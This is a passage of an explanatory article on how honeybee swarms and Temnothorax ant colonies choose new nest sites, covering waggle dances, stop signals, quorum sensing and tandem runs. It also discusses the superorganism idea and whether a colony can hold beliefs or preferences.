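# How insect colonies choose a home, and whether a colony can have beliefs and preferences

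## Colonies, swarms and the question of who decides

A social insect colony consists of one or more queens with their workers and brood, living and reproducing as a unit. All ants and termites live this way, and so do some bees and wasps. Biologists call such species eusocial. *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) defines the term broadly by three features: the generations overlap, members care for the brood together, and workers that breed little or not at all help the few that do. A honeybee colony typically holds tens of thousands of bees. Colonies of the small ant *Temnothorax* are far smaller and fit inside a crack in a rock or a hollow acorn. Both kinds of colony sometimes have to find a new home, and they do so without a leader. Biologists have worked out much of how they do it. Philosophers are also interested, because the outcome looks much like a decision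 and it is hard to say who made it.

Honeybees look for a new home when a colony reproduces. In spring the old queen leaves the hive with a large share of the workers, and a daughter queen takes over the nest. The departing bees, called a swarm, hang in a cluster, often from a branch near the old hive and seldom for more than three days. They live on honey carried in their stomachs while scouts search for a cavity. A good cavity holds about 40 litres and has an entrance of only a dozen or so square centimetres. *Temnothorax* ants usually move because their old nest has broken or deteriorated. The whole colony goes, including the queen and brood, and biologists call the move an emigration.

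A bad choice of home can kill a honeybee colony. Winter starvation is a leading cause of death for wild colonies in cold climates, and a cavity too small to hold a winter's honey makes it more likely. The bees cannot easily correct the mistake, since by autumn their comb and stores are inside. Seeley (2017), in *Life-history traits of wild honey bee colonies living in forests around Ithaca*, found that only 23% of first-year colonies survived the winter, against 84% of established ones. This gap reflects the danger of starting from nothing and does not isolate the effect of the cavity, because a new colony has to build comb and fill it in one season wherever it lives. Ants can move again if they choose badly, but each move exposes them. O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015), in *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, treat house-hunting as a vulnerable period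 in the life of a *Temnothorax* colony.

The German zoologist Martin Lindauer was the first to notice what a swarm's scouts do. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, by Seeley, Visscher and Passino, describes how he saw bees performing waggle dances on the surface of a swarm outside his institute. A honeybee repeats this pattern of movements to signal the direction and distance of a place she has visited, normally a patch of flowers. But these dancers carried no nectar or pollen, because they were advertising places to live. Seeley and Buhrman (1999), in *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, later repeated and confirmed his observations using video recordings and labelled bees.

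Suppose a swarm of 10,000 bees hangs from a branch and its scouts find five cavities, one of them clearly better than the rest. The scouts dance to advertise their finds, support builds for the best cavity, and a day or two later the whole swarm flies there. Hardly any of the scouts have been inside more than one of the five, and most of the bees have seen none. Who preferred that cavity? The queen inspected none of them. A scout that visited only the chosen cavity may have judged it good, but she could not compare it with the others. A scout that danced for a different cavity preferred that one, if anything. A few scouts may have looked at two sites, but they had no authority over the other bees.

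Seeley, Visscher and Passino compare the swarm's task to an old problem in political theory, how to turn individual preferences for different outcomes into a single choice for the group. The problem is well defined for a committee, because each member has read the list of candidates and ranked them, and a voting rule can combine the rankings. Most members of a swarm have no ranking to contribute, so the comparison is strained even before any preferences are combined.

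### Belief, preference and bearer

Philosophers use the word "belief" for any state of taking something to be so, even something as ordinary as the kettle being on. In *Collective Intentionality in Non-Human Animals*, the philosopher Robert A. Wilson lists believing, desiring, remembering and fearing among the activities that represent how things are, were or might be. Philosophers call this property of being about something "intentionality", a technical term that does not specifically concern acting on purpose. In 1874, Franz Brentano took intentionality to be the mark of the mental.

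Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit, even when they are about the same thing. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas acting on a desire means changing the world to fit it. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none has made a mistake and ought to change her mind. If she only wanted there to be milk, she has made no mistake, and she can go to the shop for some. A preference is a desire for one outcome over another.

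The words "belief" and "preference" can imply too much when applied to insects. Here, a belief-like state is one that tracks how things are, can be wrong, and guides action. A scout still dancing for a cavity that has flooded since her visit might be in such a state and be wrong. A preference-like state is a stable disposition to choose some outcomes over others. Neither definition requires language or consciousness. As Wilson points out, we usually credit people with beliefs and desires because we cannot systematically make sense of what they do otherwise. Anyone who wants to credit a bee or a colony with them will need the same kind of reason.

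The bearer of a belief or preference is the thing that has it. With people, the bearer is rarely in doubt. Your belief that it is Tuesday depends on many neurons, but you are its bearer and no neuron is. So a state can depend on many parts without those parts being its bearers. Similarly, a state can arise only in a group and still belong to an individual. A football supporter may feel a rage in the stadium that he would never feel at home, but the rage is still his. Wilson calls the general claim the social manifestation thesis. On this thesis, individuals have some properties, including psychological ones, that they show only when they belong to a certain kind of group. He contrasts it with the group mind hypothesis, on which the group itself has a mind in something like the way its members can.

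Everyday talk about what groups do will not settle which of these is right. In Wilson's example, one beaver fetches debris and another sets it in place. It would be odd to deny that the pair has built a dam. People dispute which mental states lie behind a shared action and who has them. Likewise, "the swarm chose the cavity" can be a true report of what happened and still leave open whether the swarm preferred anything.

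The same puzzle comes up with learning. In *The Hive Mind*, Borst quotes the biologists Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt, who ask whether learning, if colonies learn, happens inside the brains of single insects or is somehow spread across the colony and its surroundings. They mention ants that leave marks on poor nest sites. These marks put off other scouts, so part of the record of a bad site is on the ground rather than inside any ant.

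### The colony as an organism

Biologists had their own reasons for treating a colony as one thing. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler gave his in a lecture at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in August 1910, published the next year as *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*. He defined an organism as a coordinated system that feeds itself, reproduces, and protects itself and usually its offspring. He argued that an ant colony is "a true organism" in this sense and does not merely resemble one. It keeps itself apart from other colonies, fights to stay separate, and moves as a whole if its site becomes unfavourable. Its queen and the young winged males and females correspond to an animal's reproductive cells, and the normally sterile workers to the rest of the body. On his account, a colony can even regrow lost parts. A queen with enough stored fat will rear a new brood if her young colony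 loses its workers, and when a colony loses its queen, a worker will often develop her ovaries and start to lay.

Wheeler was much less sure what holds all this together. He was clear that the queen does not govern. He treated the Belgian writer Maurice Maeterlinck's "spirit of the hive" as poetry. He was harsher about the entelechy, a non-physical directing agency proposed by the biologist Hans Driesch, which he wanted "spanked and sent back to the metaphysical household". If biology could not explain the organism, he thought it would be better to appeal, tentatively, to consciousness and the will. But first he wanted a better account of how the parts of any organism cooperate.

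The word "superorganism" does not appear in the essay, although later writers often date it to that essay. Herbert Spencer had already used it for human societies. *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (Boomsma and Gawne, 2018) dates Wheeler's first use of the word to 1928, while Wilson dates it to 1920.

The later history of the superorganism idea is usually told as a fall and a comeback. The termite biologist Alfred Emerson kept using the idea, mainly as a source of useful analogies. By 1967 the biologist Edward O. Wilson doubted that the term had a future in research except as a metaphor. Biologists were turning to gene-based explanations, above all kin selection, in which a worker's help can spread because it benefits relatives that share her genes. *The Superorganism Revisited* (Wenseleers 2009) attributes the decline to the discovery that workers frequently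 manipulate reproduction in their own favour, often at the colony's expense. Ross Crozier wrote in 1989 that the colony "dissolves into a welter of conflicting cooperative and competitive activities".

That same year, David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober called for reviving the idea on new terms. As Canciani and colleagues explain, Wilson and Sober counted a colony as a superorganism if natural selection between colonies outweighs selection among the members within each. The revival was complete by 2009, when Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson published *The Superorganism*. *Swarms, Colonies, Flocks, and Schools*, an online Metanexus essay, reproduces their table of correspondences, in which colony members match cells, the nest matches skin and skeleton, and communication among members matches the nervous system. Edward Wilson was willing to apply the word "superorganism" to any eusocial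 colony, while Hölldobler kept it for colonies in which competition over breeding has largely or wholly disappeared.

Boomsma and Gawne think it is wrong to say that Wheeler's idea fell out of favor and then returned. Biologists seldom cited his essay in the decades after 1911, which Boomsma and Gawne attribute to its thesis being taken for granted. They argue that critics in the 1960s rejected a caricature of it, a vague harmony that others had read into nature at every scale, and that a different idea later returned under the old name. Wheeler required queens and workers to differ in bodily form, as germ cells differ from the rest of an animal. Twyman and Gardner (2026) still find it necessary to separate his sense, which rests on caste, from later ones that rest on selection. The dispute matters less for ants and honeybees than for simpler societies, because both have distinct queen and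 worker castes and so meet Wheeler's requirement.

### Organisms without minds

A colony could be an organism, or very like one, without having any beliefs. An oak is an organism, and we don't usually attribute beliefs to it. Wheeler himself said that an ant colony, if we could watch it all at once, would look like a gigantic shelled amoeba with the files of workers as its outstretched limbs, and most people don't suppose that amoebas think. When O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues removed ants from inside the nest, the colony evacuated. When they removed ants at the edge of the area being scouted, the colony drew back into the nest. They took this as support for the superorganism idea, since the whole society had reacted much as one animal would. But a sea anemone also pulls in when something nips its tentacles. We would expect a coordinated and fitting response from an organism whether or not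 it had beliefs about predators.

A colony could also have preferences without being an organism. Conflict over who lays eggs counts against calling the colony an organism, at least on the stricter definitions, but it is hard to see how it counts against a swarm's preferring one cavity to another. Francis Ratnieks and Kern Reeve similarly argued in 1992, in a passage that Boomsma and Gawne reprint, that a colony's foragers may well show the properties of a superorganism even if there is conflict in other areas of the colony's life. House-hunting looks like a good example of this, since all the bees will have to live in whatever cavity they get.

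Wilson notes that mental states were not central to early writing on superorganisms, and that entomologists, notably Seeley, have since defended the group mind hypothesis for honeybees. Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson write of a "distributed colony intelligence" greater than that of any member. In the same book, they write that each insect "has a mind of its own", though a modest one.

There are four possible answers to the question of who preferred the cavity. The first is that any beliefs and preferences belong to individual bees, and "the swarm preferred it" is shorthand for what they did together. The second is that the preference belongs to the colony as a whole, and no bee has it, just as no neuron has yours. The third is that each bee has attitudes of her own, and the colony has others that are not simply theirs added up. The fourth is that the bees follow rules, the swarm moves as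 a result, and belief and preference are figures of speech at both levels.

Each answer has, or could have, defenders. The philosopher John Searle holds that all intentionality must exist inside individual heads. He is writing about people, but applied to bees, his view implies that the colony has no intentionality, though individual bees might. According to Wilson, Georg Theiner thinks the hive is the thinker and its parts have no minds, so he takes "hive cognition" to be the cognition of one individual made of bees. Wilson himself comes closest to saying both. He thinks a single insect has some limited intentionality, mostly perceptual, but doubts that it amounts to belief, and he finds something richer in what the hive does. Bryce Huebner is harder to place because he defends a minimal kind of collective mentality in social insects but thinks it is misleading to credit them with beliefs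 and desires.

The answer may differ for belief and preference. A scout that has crawled around inside a cavity could plausibly have a belief-like state about that cavity. But a ranking of all five cavities, if one exists, seems to require a holder that has had some contact with all five, and in the example only the swarm has.

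## How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest site

Only a small minority of the bees in a swarm help choose its home. These scouts are a few hundred of the oldest workers. The others hang quietly in the cluster, probably to save energy for the flight. In the three small swarms of tagged bees that Seeley and Buhrman filmed, between 47 and 149 bees danced in each, roughly 2% to 4% of the swarm.

Each of these swarms needed about 12 to 16 hours of dancing, spread over three days. The steps overlap, so some scouts are still finding cavities when others have already lost interest in theirs.

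### Search and inspection

Scouts search independently and in all directions. Those from the three tagged swarms reported 13, 5 and 11 sites, which were about two kilometres away on average. A scout's discovery has no effect on the cluster until she returns and dances.

A scout typically spends about 15 minutes on her first visit to a cavity. Lindauer concluded that she takes account of shelter from wind and sun, dryness, sturdiness, the absence of ants, and the distance from the old hive. He also saw scouts inspect and reject a mouse hole and a large storage box. One small swarm rejected his nest boxes until he halved the volume of one, and then it promptly moved in. Seeley (1977) took these observations as a sign that bees measure volume. When he offered a swarm a 5-litre box and a 25-litre box, it favoured the larger, even after he swapped the volumes. According to later work by Seeley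 and colleagues, bees also prefer a roomy cavity to have a small, south-facing entrance that is several metres above the ground and opens at the cavity floor.

Scouts keep going back to a site they like, and they notice if it gets worse. Much of the evidence comes from Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has hardly any trees, so swarms depend on the boxes that researchers bring. In one trial, more than 15 bees had gathered at a 40-litre box with a small entrance. The researchers made the entrance four times larger, and within half an hour most of the bees had gone. In another trial, they did the same to a swarm's favourite box when the only alternative was a 15-litre box that had drawn one or two bees all morning. Less than an hour later, the swarm took off towards the 15-litre box.

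A scout's response to a site therefore depends on the site's present condition, and not only on its condition when she found it, but only while she keeps visiting. We would expect this sensitivity to change of a belief-like state, among other things.

### The waggle dance and recruitment

A scout who likes a cavity flies back and dances on the surface of the cluster. In each circuit of the dance, she runs forward, shaking her abdomen from side to side, and then circles back to where she started. The length of the run indicates how far away the site is, and its angle indicates the direction.

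Scouts dance more circuits for better sites. Researchers on Appledore measured this effect in seven trials with a good box of 40 litres and a mediocre one of 15. They marked 78 scouts individually and counted every circuit each one danced over all her trips. Scouts from the good box averaged 89 circuits, and scouts from the mediocre box averaged 29. About 80% of the scouts from the good box danced at least once, compared with 49% of the others. Both groups spent about the same time on their first inspections, so the good box did not simply get more attention.

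Individual scouts vary widely around these averages. If you pick one scout at random from each box, the scout from the mediocre box will have danced at least as much as the one from the good box about one time in five. This individual variation averages out in larger groups. When the researchers drew six scouts from each box and added up their circuits, the good box had the higher total in all 40 comparisons.

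So a single scout's dance is weak evidence of how good her site is, and weak evidence that she has a stable preference for good sites. She might still judge cavities consistently and vary only in how much she dances. The combined dancing of half a dozen scouts, however, is a reliable guide to a site's quality.

Lindauer thought that dances for better sites were livelier as well as longer. Film later showed that a lively dancer spends less time circling back between runs, so she fits more circuits into each minute. Her liveliness probably affects recruitment only through these extra circuits.

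The first bee to find a site is more likely to dance for it than later visitors are. In the trials with marked scouts, 12 of the 14 discoverers danced after their first visit, compared with 35 of the 64 later visitors. This makes sense because the swarm may lose the site if its discoverer doesn't dance.

A bee that follows a dance learns where the site is, then flies out and inspects it herself. She dances for it only if she finds it good enough. A scout who overrates a poor cavity can therefore send other bees to look at it, but she cannot make them advertise it. Bees seem to choose at random which dance to follow, so each site should gain visitors roughly in proportion to the number of circuits scouts dance for it.

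Recruitment can be quick and precise. One morning in July 2007, two scouts found a good box and a mediocre one within six minutes of each other. The boxes stood 40 metres apart, about 240 metres from the swarm. Both scouts flew back to the cluster, but only the one from the good box danced. She performed 162 circuits in six minutes. By the time she finished, observers counted 23 bees outside the good box and none outside the other.

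### How fading favours the better site

After dancing, a scout flies back to her site, returns to the cluster and dances again, but with fewer circuits each time. Seeley (2003), in *Consensus building during nest-site selection in honey bee swarms*, measured an average drop of about 16 circuits per trip. In the trials with 78 marked scouts, the drop was about 17. A scout stops visiting a site soon after she stops dancing for it.

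This happens whether the site is good or bad. Seeley and Buhrman looked at 20 bees that had each danced more than five times in a day for the same site. The dances of 17 of them tended to get shorter, including those of bees advertising the site that eventually won. These bees lost interest even though they were visiting a good cavity where more and more scouts were arriving. Seeley and Buhrman inferred that the cause is at least partly internal to the bee.

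It may seem odd that bees should lose interest in a good site. But a small example shows how this helps the swarm to choose it. Suppose a scout from a good site performs 90 circuits on her first return, a scout from a mediocre site performs 30, and both drop 15 circuits per trip. Seeley and colleagues add up the totals:

- Good site: 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits.
- Mediocre site: 30 + 15 = 45 circuits.

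The first dance for the good site was three times as long, but the total number of circuits is seven times as large because the scout also makes more trips before she stops. If the first dance has n circuits and each later dance has d fewer, the total is n(n + d)/2d, as long as d divides n exactly. The total therefore grows roughly with the square of the length of the first dance, although Seeley and colleagues describe the advantage of better sites as nearly exponential.

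Suppose four scouts have found each site, and every 60 circuits recruit one new scout who likes the site as much as her recruiter did. Before they stop, the four scouts from the good site perform 1,260 circuits and recruit 21 new scouts. The four from the mediocre site perform 180 circuits and recruit three. In the next round, the 21 recruit about 110 more, and the three recruit about two. Support for the good site grows rapidly while support for the mediocre one shrinks, although no bee has compared them.

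The figure of 60 is invented, and a real swarm would start to run out of uncommitted scouts. Each recruit would then take more circuits to win, which would make things worse for the mediocre site. If the good site did not exist, bees looking for a dance to follow would find only dances for the mediocre one, and each recruit might take only 30 circuits. The original four scouts would bring in six recruits, and support would grow. A swarm can therefore settle for a mediocre home when its scouts have found nothing better.

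If their dances didn't fade, the scouts in the example would dance 90 and 30 circuits on every trip. The good site would still lead, but the mediocre one would never lose a supporter. Seeley and colleagues varied the rate of fading in a computer model of a swarm. When dances faded more slowly than in real bees, several sites often attracted enough scouts at once and the decision split. When dances faded faster, the swarm struggled to gather enough support for any site. A loss of 15 to 20 circuits per trip worked best, which is close to the rate in real bees.

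Much of the agreement in the tagged swarms came from bees that stopped dancing. Lindauer had suggested that dancers influence one another, because he saw some bees give up one site and later dance for another. Seeley and Buhrman found that such conversions were less common than dropping out. Of the bees that first danced for a site the swarm did not choose, between 67% and 80% had stopped dancing by the last hour before take-off, and all the others had switched to the chosen site. Over the whole process, at least three-quarters of the dancers in each swarm advertised only one site.

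Two of the three swarms reached agreement easily because, in each, only one site ever drew strong support. In the third swarm, support was more divided. One site took an early lead but then lost support. By the evening of the first full day, 13 bees were dancing for a second site and 9 for a third. The third site pulled ahead the next morning, before rain stopped the dancing. The following day, every dancer advertised that site, and just before noon the swarm took off toward it.

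### Stop signals

Each scout's dancing fades independently, but scouts also interfere with one another's dances. In 2012, biologists reported that scouts do this with the stop signal, a short vibration already known from foraging. A forager that has met an attacker at a food source comes back and gives the signal while butting nestmates who are visiting the same source. The more of these signals a dancer receives, the more likely she is to quit, though she usually doesn't stop at once.

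The researchers began with close-up recordings of 40 dancing scouts on two swarms. Of these scouts, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals from 40 different bees. A typical sender followed the dancer for about three circuits, lunged at her, and pressed her own head against the dancer while vibrating for about a fifth of a second. The dancers stopped, on average, 36 seconds after the signals began.

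Signals and endings might both just become more likely as a dance goes on, without the signals making the dancers stop. If so, long dances should attract many signals from about the middle onwards. But when the researchers recorded 525 signals during 109 dances on three more swarms, the signals were heavily concentrated in the last few circuits, even in long dances. This is fairly good evidence that the signals cut dances short, though it rests on timing, and the researchers did not deliver any signals themselves.

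The next experiment tested which scouts send stop signals to which dancers. The researchers gave two swarms, one at a time, a choice between two identical nest boxes on an island without natural cavities. They painted visiting scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other, followed dancers with a microphone, and watched which bees butted them. While the two boxes were competing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and 24 from scouts of their own. The numbers of pink and yellow scouts could not explain so large a difference.

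The pattern changed when scouts began to prepare the swarm for flight. From then on, dancers received 185 signals from scouts of the other box and 210 from scouts of their own, about as expected from the numbers of marked scouts. So each group of scouts mainly held back the other until the decision, after which scouts shut down dancing in general. This helps ensure that all the scouts are back at the cluster when the swarm leaves.

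Two more swarms had only one box to consider. If scouts use the signal mainly against rivals, these scouts should have used it much less before the decision, and they did. Only 26% of dancers received stop signals in that period, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. After the decision, the figures were 86% with one box and 77% with two. Each arrangement involved only two swarms, but the two results are consistent with each other.

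This is an example of what biologists call cross-inhibition, in which supporters of one option suppress supporters of another. Mathematical models suggest that it can break a deadlock between equally good sites. It is not clear how a scout recognises a dance for a rival site. She might read the location from the dance, or smell the other box on the dancer. Scouts probably didn't rely on the paint, because they had also signalled to unpainted dancers.

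Either way, the sender only has to recognize that the dance is for a site other than her own. She could do this without having visited the rival site or formed an opinion of it. In the experiment the boxes were identical, so the pink scouts had no reason to think the yellow box worse.

### Quorum, piping and take-off

At some point the scouts have to stop advertising and get the swarm moving. They usually agree on a site before take-off, but they may not be waiting for agreement. Lindauer followed 19 swarms to take-off. In 17 of them, all the dancers were advertising the same site beforehand, but the other two took off with their dancers still divided. Nobody had seen scouts going from dance to dance to check for agreement, either.

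In *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) tested another possibility, that scouts respond to a quorum, meaning a large enough number of bees at one site. They attached each nest box to a dark hut, with a pane of glass between them, so that an observer in the hut could count the scouts in the box. They also placed microphones in the cluster to detect piping, a vibration that scouts produce to get other bees ready to fly.

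In all four swarms studied, piping began only when at least 10 to 15 bees were present at one of the boxes. Agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping. One swarm began piping twice in a day when its dancers were almost evenly split between two boxes. In another, nearly all the dancing was for a single box throughout, yet piping did not start until about 20 bees were there. The piping stopped when the number fell to about 10 and resumed when the bees came back.

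This was still only a correlation, so Seeley and Visscher manipulated the number of scouts meeting in one box, in an experiment that Seeley and colleagues describe. Each swarm found a single good box in one trial and five identical good boxes close together in the other, so that its scouts spread themselves among the five. Swarms took off after an average of 196 minutes with one box and 442 minutes with five, and all four swarms showed a marked delay. Dances for five neighbouring boxes all point to practically the same place, so disagreement is not a plausible explanation. Plenty of scouts supported that place, but it took much longer for enough of them to gather at any one box.

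When 15 scouts are at a box, about 150 are visiting it altogether, since scouts spend most of their time back at the cluster. How a scout senses the number of bees at a site is uncertain. There is enough light near the entrance for her to see other bees. She might also go by touch, because scouts at a busy site often run about and bump into one another.

Seeley and Visscher suggest that a quorum balances speed and accuracy well. If scouts had to wait for complete agreement, one bee that kept dancing for a poor site could delay the whole swarm while it used up its honey and risked getting soaked. If a single scout could start the move, her mistake could commit the swarm to a bad home. Similarly, in the model that varied fading, a low quorum made decisions fast but often wrong, a high one made them slow but more accurate, and 15 to 20 bees was a good compromise.

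The quorum also lets a scout start the move without knowing how support is divided across the swarm. She responds to the number of bees around her at one site. That number reflects many separate inspections, but she doesn't need to know whether there are any other sites.

Once the scouts at a site have reached a quorum, they return to the cluster and begin piping. A piping scout scrambles among the other bees, stopping every second or so to press her thorax against one of them and vibrate her wing muscles. The bees respond by shivering until their flight muscles reach the 33 to 35°C they need to fly. According to Rittschof and Seeley (2008), piping starts about an hour before take-off. Scouts can still call off the preparations. One of Seeley and Visscher's swarms twice stopped piping as storm clouds gathered, although many bees remained at the favoured box.

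The warm-up usually gives bees dancing for other sites time to stop. When the bees are hot enough, scouts set off the launch with buzz-runs, running around buzzing their wings and butting into other bees, as BeeCraft's *The astonishing behavioural versatility of nest-site scouts* describes. The cluster breaks up into a cloud of flying bees, and the few that know the way must steer thousands of others.

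### How well swarms choose, and how they fail

To find out whether this process leads a swarm to the best available site, researchers on Appledore gave five swarms, one at a time, a choice of five boxes. One good box held 40 litres, and four mediocre ones held 15 litres each. Four of the five swarms chose the good box. A swarm choosing at random would do so one time in five, and the chance of exactly four out of five doing so would be 0.0064. In two of the four successful trials, scouts found a mediocre box about four hours before they found the good one, so those swarms did not simply take the first box they found.

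The researchers called the 40-litre box better because earlier swarms had preferred it, so the test might show only that swarms have consistent tastes. But survival records suggest that the preference is sensible. A colony in a 40-litre hive had a 74% chance of surviving the winter, compared with 28% for a colony in a 15-litre hive.

A swarm failed to choose the 40-litre box only once. Two scouts had been inside the box, but neither danced for it. Hardly any support built up there, and the swarm chose one of the mediocre boxes. Since the scouts' discovery of the best site did not affect the swarm's choice, we cannot assume that a swarm, if it has beliefs, believes everything its scouts have found out.

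A swarm can also fail when two sites both gain strong support. Scouts respond to a quorum and do not check for agreement, so they can start the warm-up while their dancers are still divided, and sometimes the division lasts until take-off. Seeley and Visscher watched one swarm take off with many scouts at each of two boxes. The cloud of bees split around a building, with some on the side towards one box and some on the side towards the other. The larger group moved about 40 metres towards its box and stopped. Only about ten bees reached the box, and the rest went back and clustered again. Over the next hour scouts built up a clear majority for that same box, and the swarm took off again and moved in.

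Lindauer's two divided swarms had similar trouble, splitting in the air and having to settle again. One later reached agreement and moved successfully, but the other had lost its queen in the confusion and could not survive as a colony without her.

In these cases it is hard to say that the swarm preferred either site when it took off. Each site had many committed scouts, and the swarm as a whole had no settled disposition to go to either. If swarms have preferences, they do not have them all the time, and a swarm may take off without one.

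### The open-nesting *Apis florea*

All of this concerns the western honeybee, *Apis mellifera*, which nests in cavities. The red dwarf honeybee of Asia, *Apis florea*, builds a single small comb in the open, usually around a shaded twig. Good cavities are scarce and vary a lot, so a western honeybee swarm benefits from comparing them carefully. Suitable twigs are common and often about equally good, so an *A. florea* swarm mainly needs its bees to stay together when they leave.

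Its scouts also perform waggle dances, but they seem to lack some of the behaviour that lets a western honeybee swarm choose the best cavity. Their dances do not appear to fade from trip to trip in the same way, and they do not repeatedly re-inspect a site. Bees that have not danced for any site also pipe, so piping is unlikely to signal that scouts have reached a quorum at a site. Swarms take off while dancers are still indicating different places. Broad agreement on a direction seems to be enough, and the bees can choose a particular branch in flight.

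## How a Temnothorax colony chooses and moves

Like western honeybees, *Temnothorax* ants live in cavities that vary in quality, so they benefit from choosing carefully. But they travel on foot, and a scout has to lead or carry her nestmates to a distant site because she cannot tell them where it is by dancing.

A colony has between a few dozen and a few hundred workers. The crevices and acorns it lives in are fragile, so it probably has to move often. Biologists can easily make a colony move in the lab, because it will settle in a cavity between two microscope slides and leave when the roof is lifted off. They can mark each worker with her own combination of paint spots, or glue a radio tag half a millimetre square to her back, and then follow every ant throughout the move. This would be extremely hard with a swarm of 10,000 bees.

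Most of the evidence comes from *T. albipennis*, which researchers collect on the south coast of England, and from two American species, *T. curvispinosus* and *T. rugatulus*. All three go through much the same steps, though the numbers differ.

### From the old nest to the new

A minority of workers organise the move. Pratt (2005), in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, filmed two moves by each of three colonies of marked ants. About three-quarters of the workers never brought anyone to the new nest. In *T. albipennis* about two-thirds never do, according to *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration*. These ants mostly wait in the old nest with the queen and brood until a scout carries them to the new one.

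Scouts search the surroundings and go inside any cavity they find. They prefer cavities that are dark and roomy, with a high ceiling and a narrow entrance. Franks, Stuttard and colleagues (2015), in *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*, suggest that light matters because it indicates holes in the walls, which could also let in enemies or bad weather. Experimenters can turn a poor nest into a good one by covering its glass roof with a red filter, which makes the inside look dark to the ants.

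Pratt tested the preferences of whole colonies with three nest designs. Nest A was roomy with an entrance 1.6 mm wide, nest B had the same cavity with an entrance three times as wide, and nest C was smaller with an even wider entrance. Twelve colonies chose between each pair. They preferred A to B, B to C, and A to C. They tended to reject B when A was available and accept it when the alternative was C, so they were not simply taking any nest above some fixed standard.

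A scout who likes a site usually waits before recruiting nestmates to it. In Pratt's films, the average delay was 44 minutes at a good nest and 100 minutes at a mediocre one. The difference was very clear in one colony, weak in another and absent in the third. During the delay, the scout leaves the site and comes back several times. Waiting slows the move, but it gives her and her nestmates time to find a better site.

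When she does recruit, she begins with tandem runs, returning to the old nest and slowly leading a single ant, usually another active worker, to the site. Most runs break up on the way. In Pratt's colonies 73% of followers lost their leader, but even a broken run makes the follower much more likely to find the site. A follower who reaches the site inspects it herself, as a bee does after following a dance, and may start recruiting too.

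Later, scouts switch to carrying the remaining ants and brood, one at a time, from the old nest to the new one. Franks and colleagues describe carrying as three times as fast as tandem running. In Pratt's colonies, a round trip averaged 14 minutes for a tandem run and just under 6 for a carry, partly because ants that carry make many trips and get faster with practice. Tandem runs are probably worth the extra time early on because followers learn the route and can then recruit.

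Of the 150 recruiters Pratt recorded, 65 led tandem runs and later switched to carrying nestmates, 80 carried from the start, and 5 only led tandem runs. Once an ant had begun to carry, she never went back to leading tandem runs from the old nest, though a few led "reverse" tandem runs from the new nest back to the old one.

### How scouts respond to a quorum

A scout is more likely to carry when there are more nestmates at the new site. Pratt described this with a formula:

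p = N^k / (N^k + T^k)

Here p is the chance that a scout carries a nestmate rather than leading a tandem run, and N is the number of other ants at the site on her last visit. T is the threshold, the number at which the chance is one half, and k sets how steeply the chance rises around it. From 248 decisions, Pratt estimated that T is 5.8 and k is 1.7, so T^k is about 19.9. The chance of carrying then works out as follows:

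- With 2 ants at the site: 3.2 / (3.2 + 19.9), or 14%.
- With 6 ants: 21.0 / (21.0 + 19.9), or 51%.
- With 20 ants: 162.8 / (162.8 + 19.9), or 89%.

This rise is more gradual than the word "quorum" suggests. If k were 10, a scout would practically never carry with 2 ants there and practically always carry with 20. But the curve combines the decisions of many ants, so it could look this gradual even if each ant switched abruptly, as long as they switched at different numbers. T also fell with experience, from 8.2 for an ant's first recruitment to 4.1 for later ones. In *T. albipennis*, T was lower overall, at 3.6, and rose with experience.

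The formula does not show that scouts respond to the number of ants in a site. A site fills up during a move, so scouts would produce a similar curve if they always led a few tandem runs and then began carrying, however many ants were there. To rule this out, Pratt let colonies begin moving and then changed what newly arriving scouts would find. Eleven scouts found an empty nest, and nine of them began with a tandem run. Nine found a nest full of ants, and six of them began by carrying. Another seven entered an empty chamber with about 20 nestmates just above it, behind a fine mesh. All seven led tandem runs, as most scouts did in the empty nest.

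The samples are small, but an earlier experiment with *T. albipennis* gave a similar result. Scouts apparently have to touch their nestmates to detect a quorum. In *T. albipennis*, they judge this by how often they meet other ants, which depends on both how many ants are in the site and how crowded it is. A scout seems to need about two minutes to tell whether a site has a quorum.

The mesh experiment also bears on whether a single ant can have a belief-like state. If a scout has such a state about how busy a site is, the mesh made that state false, and she acted on it. But we could simply say that she needs a certain rate of contact before she starts carrying, and didn't get it. We can't tell from the experiment which description is better.

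The evidence from memory is stronger. Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2017), in *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, let some colonies of *T. albipennis* explore a nest for a week. They then replaced it with an identical one that no ant had entered, and destroyed the colonies' old home. In 6 of 16 colonies, the first ant to reach the new nest started carrying before any other worker had been inside. She had no scent marks or nestmates there to guide her, so she must have been relying on memory.

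In other trials, Stroeymeyt and colleagues counted how often each ant had visited the familiar nest before the move, and estimated the chance that she would carry nestmates to it when none were there yet. The chance was 89% for the quarter of informed ants with the most visits, 23% for the next quarter, and zero for the rest. The frequent visitors showed no such readiness when they recruited to an unfamiliar nest, so the difference seems to depend on what they knew about the familiar site rather than on how bold they were.

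The number of ants in a site can also reflect how much of the time the site is good, without any individual ant needing to work this out. Franks and colleagues gave colonies a choice between a constantly mediocre nest and one that they switched between good and poor every few minutes by moving a filter. Colonies that moved chose the changing nest in 33% of cases when it was good a quarter of the time, 48% when it was good half the time, and 81% when it was good three-quarters of the time. Only the difference between 33% and 81% was statistically significant.

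Franks and colleagues explain this with a model in which ants gather in the nest while it is good and drift away while it is poor. The number of ants inside acts as a running average of the nest's quality, and the quorum depends on that number, so no ant in the model has to calculate an average. The experiment did not rule out that some real ants do, since a scout that returned several times would have seen the nest in both conditions.

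### Delay or threshold

There are two main accounts of how scouts make a colony favour the better site. They give individual ants different amounts to do.

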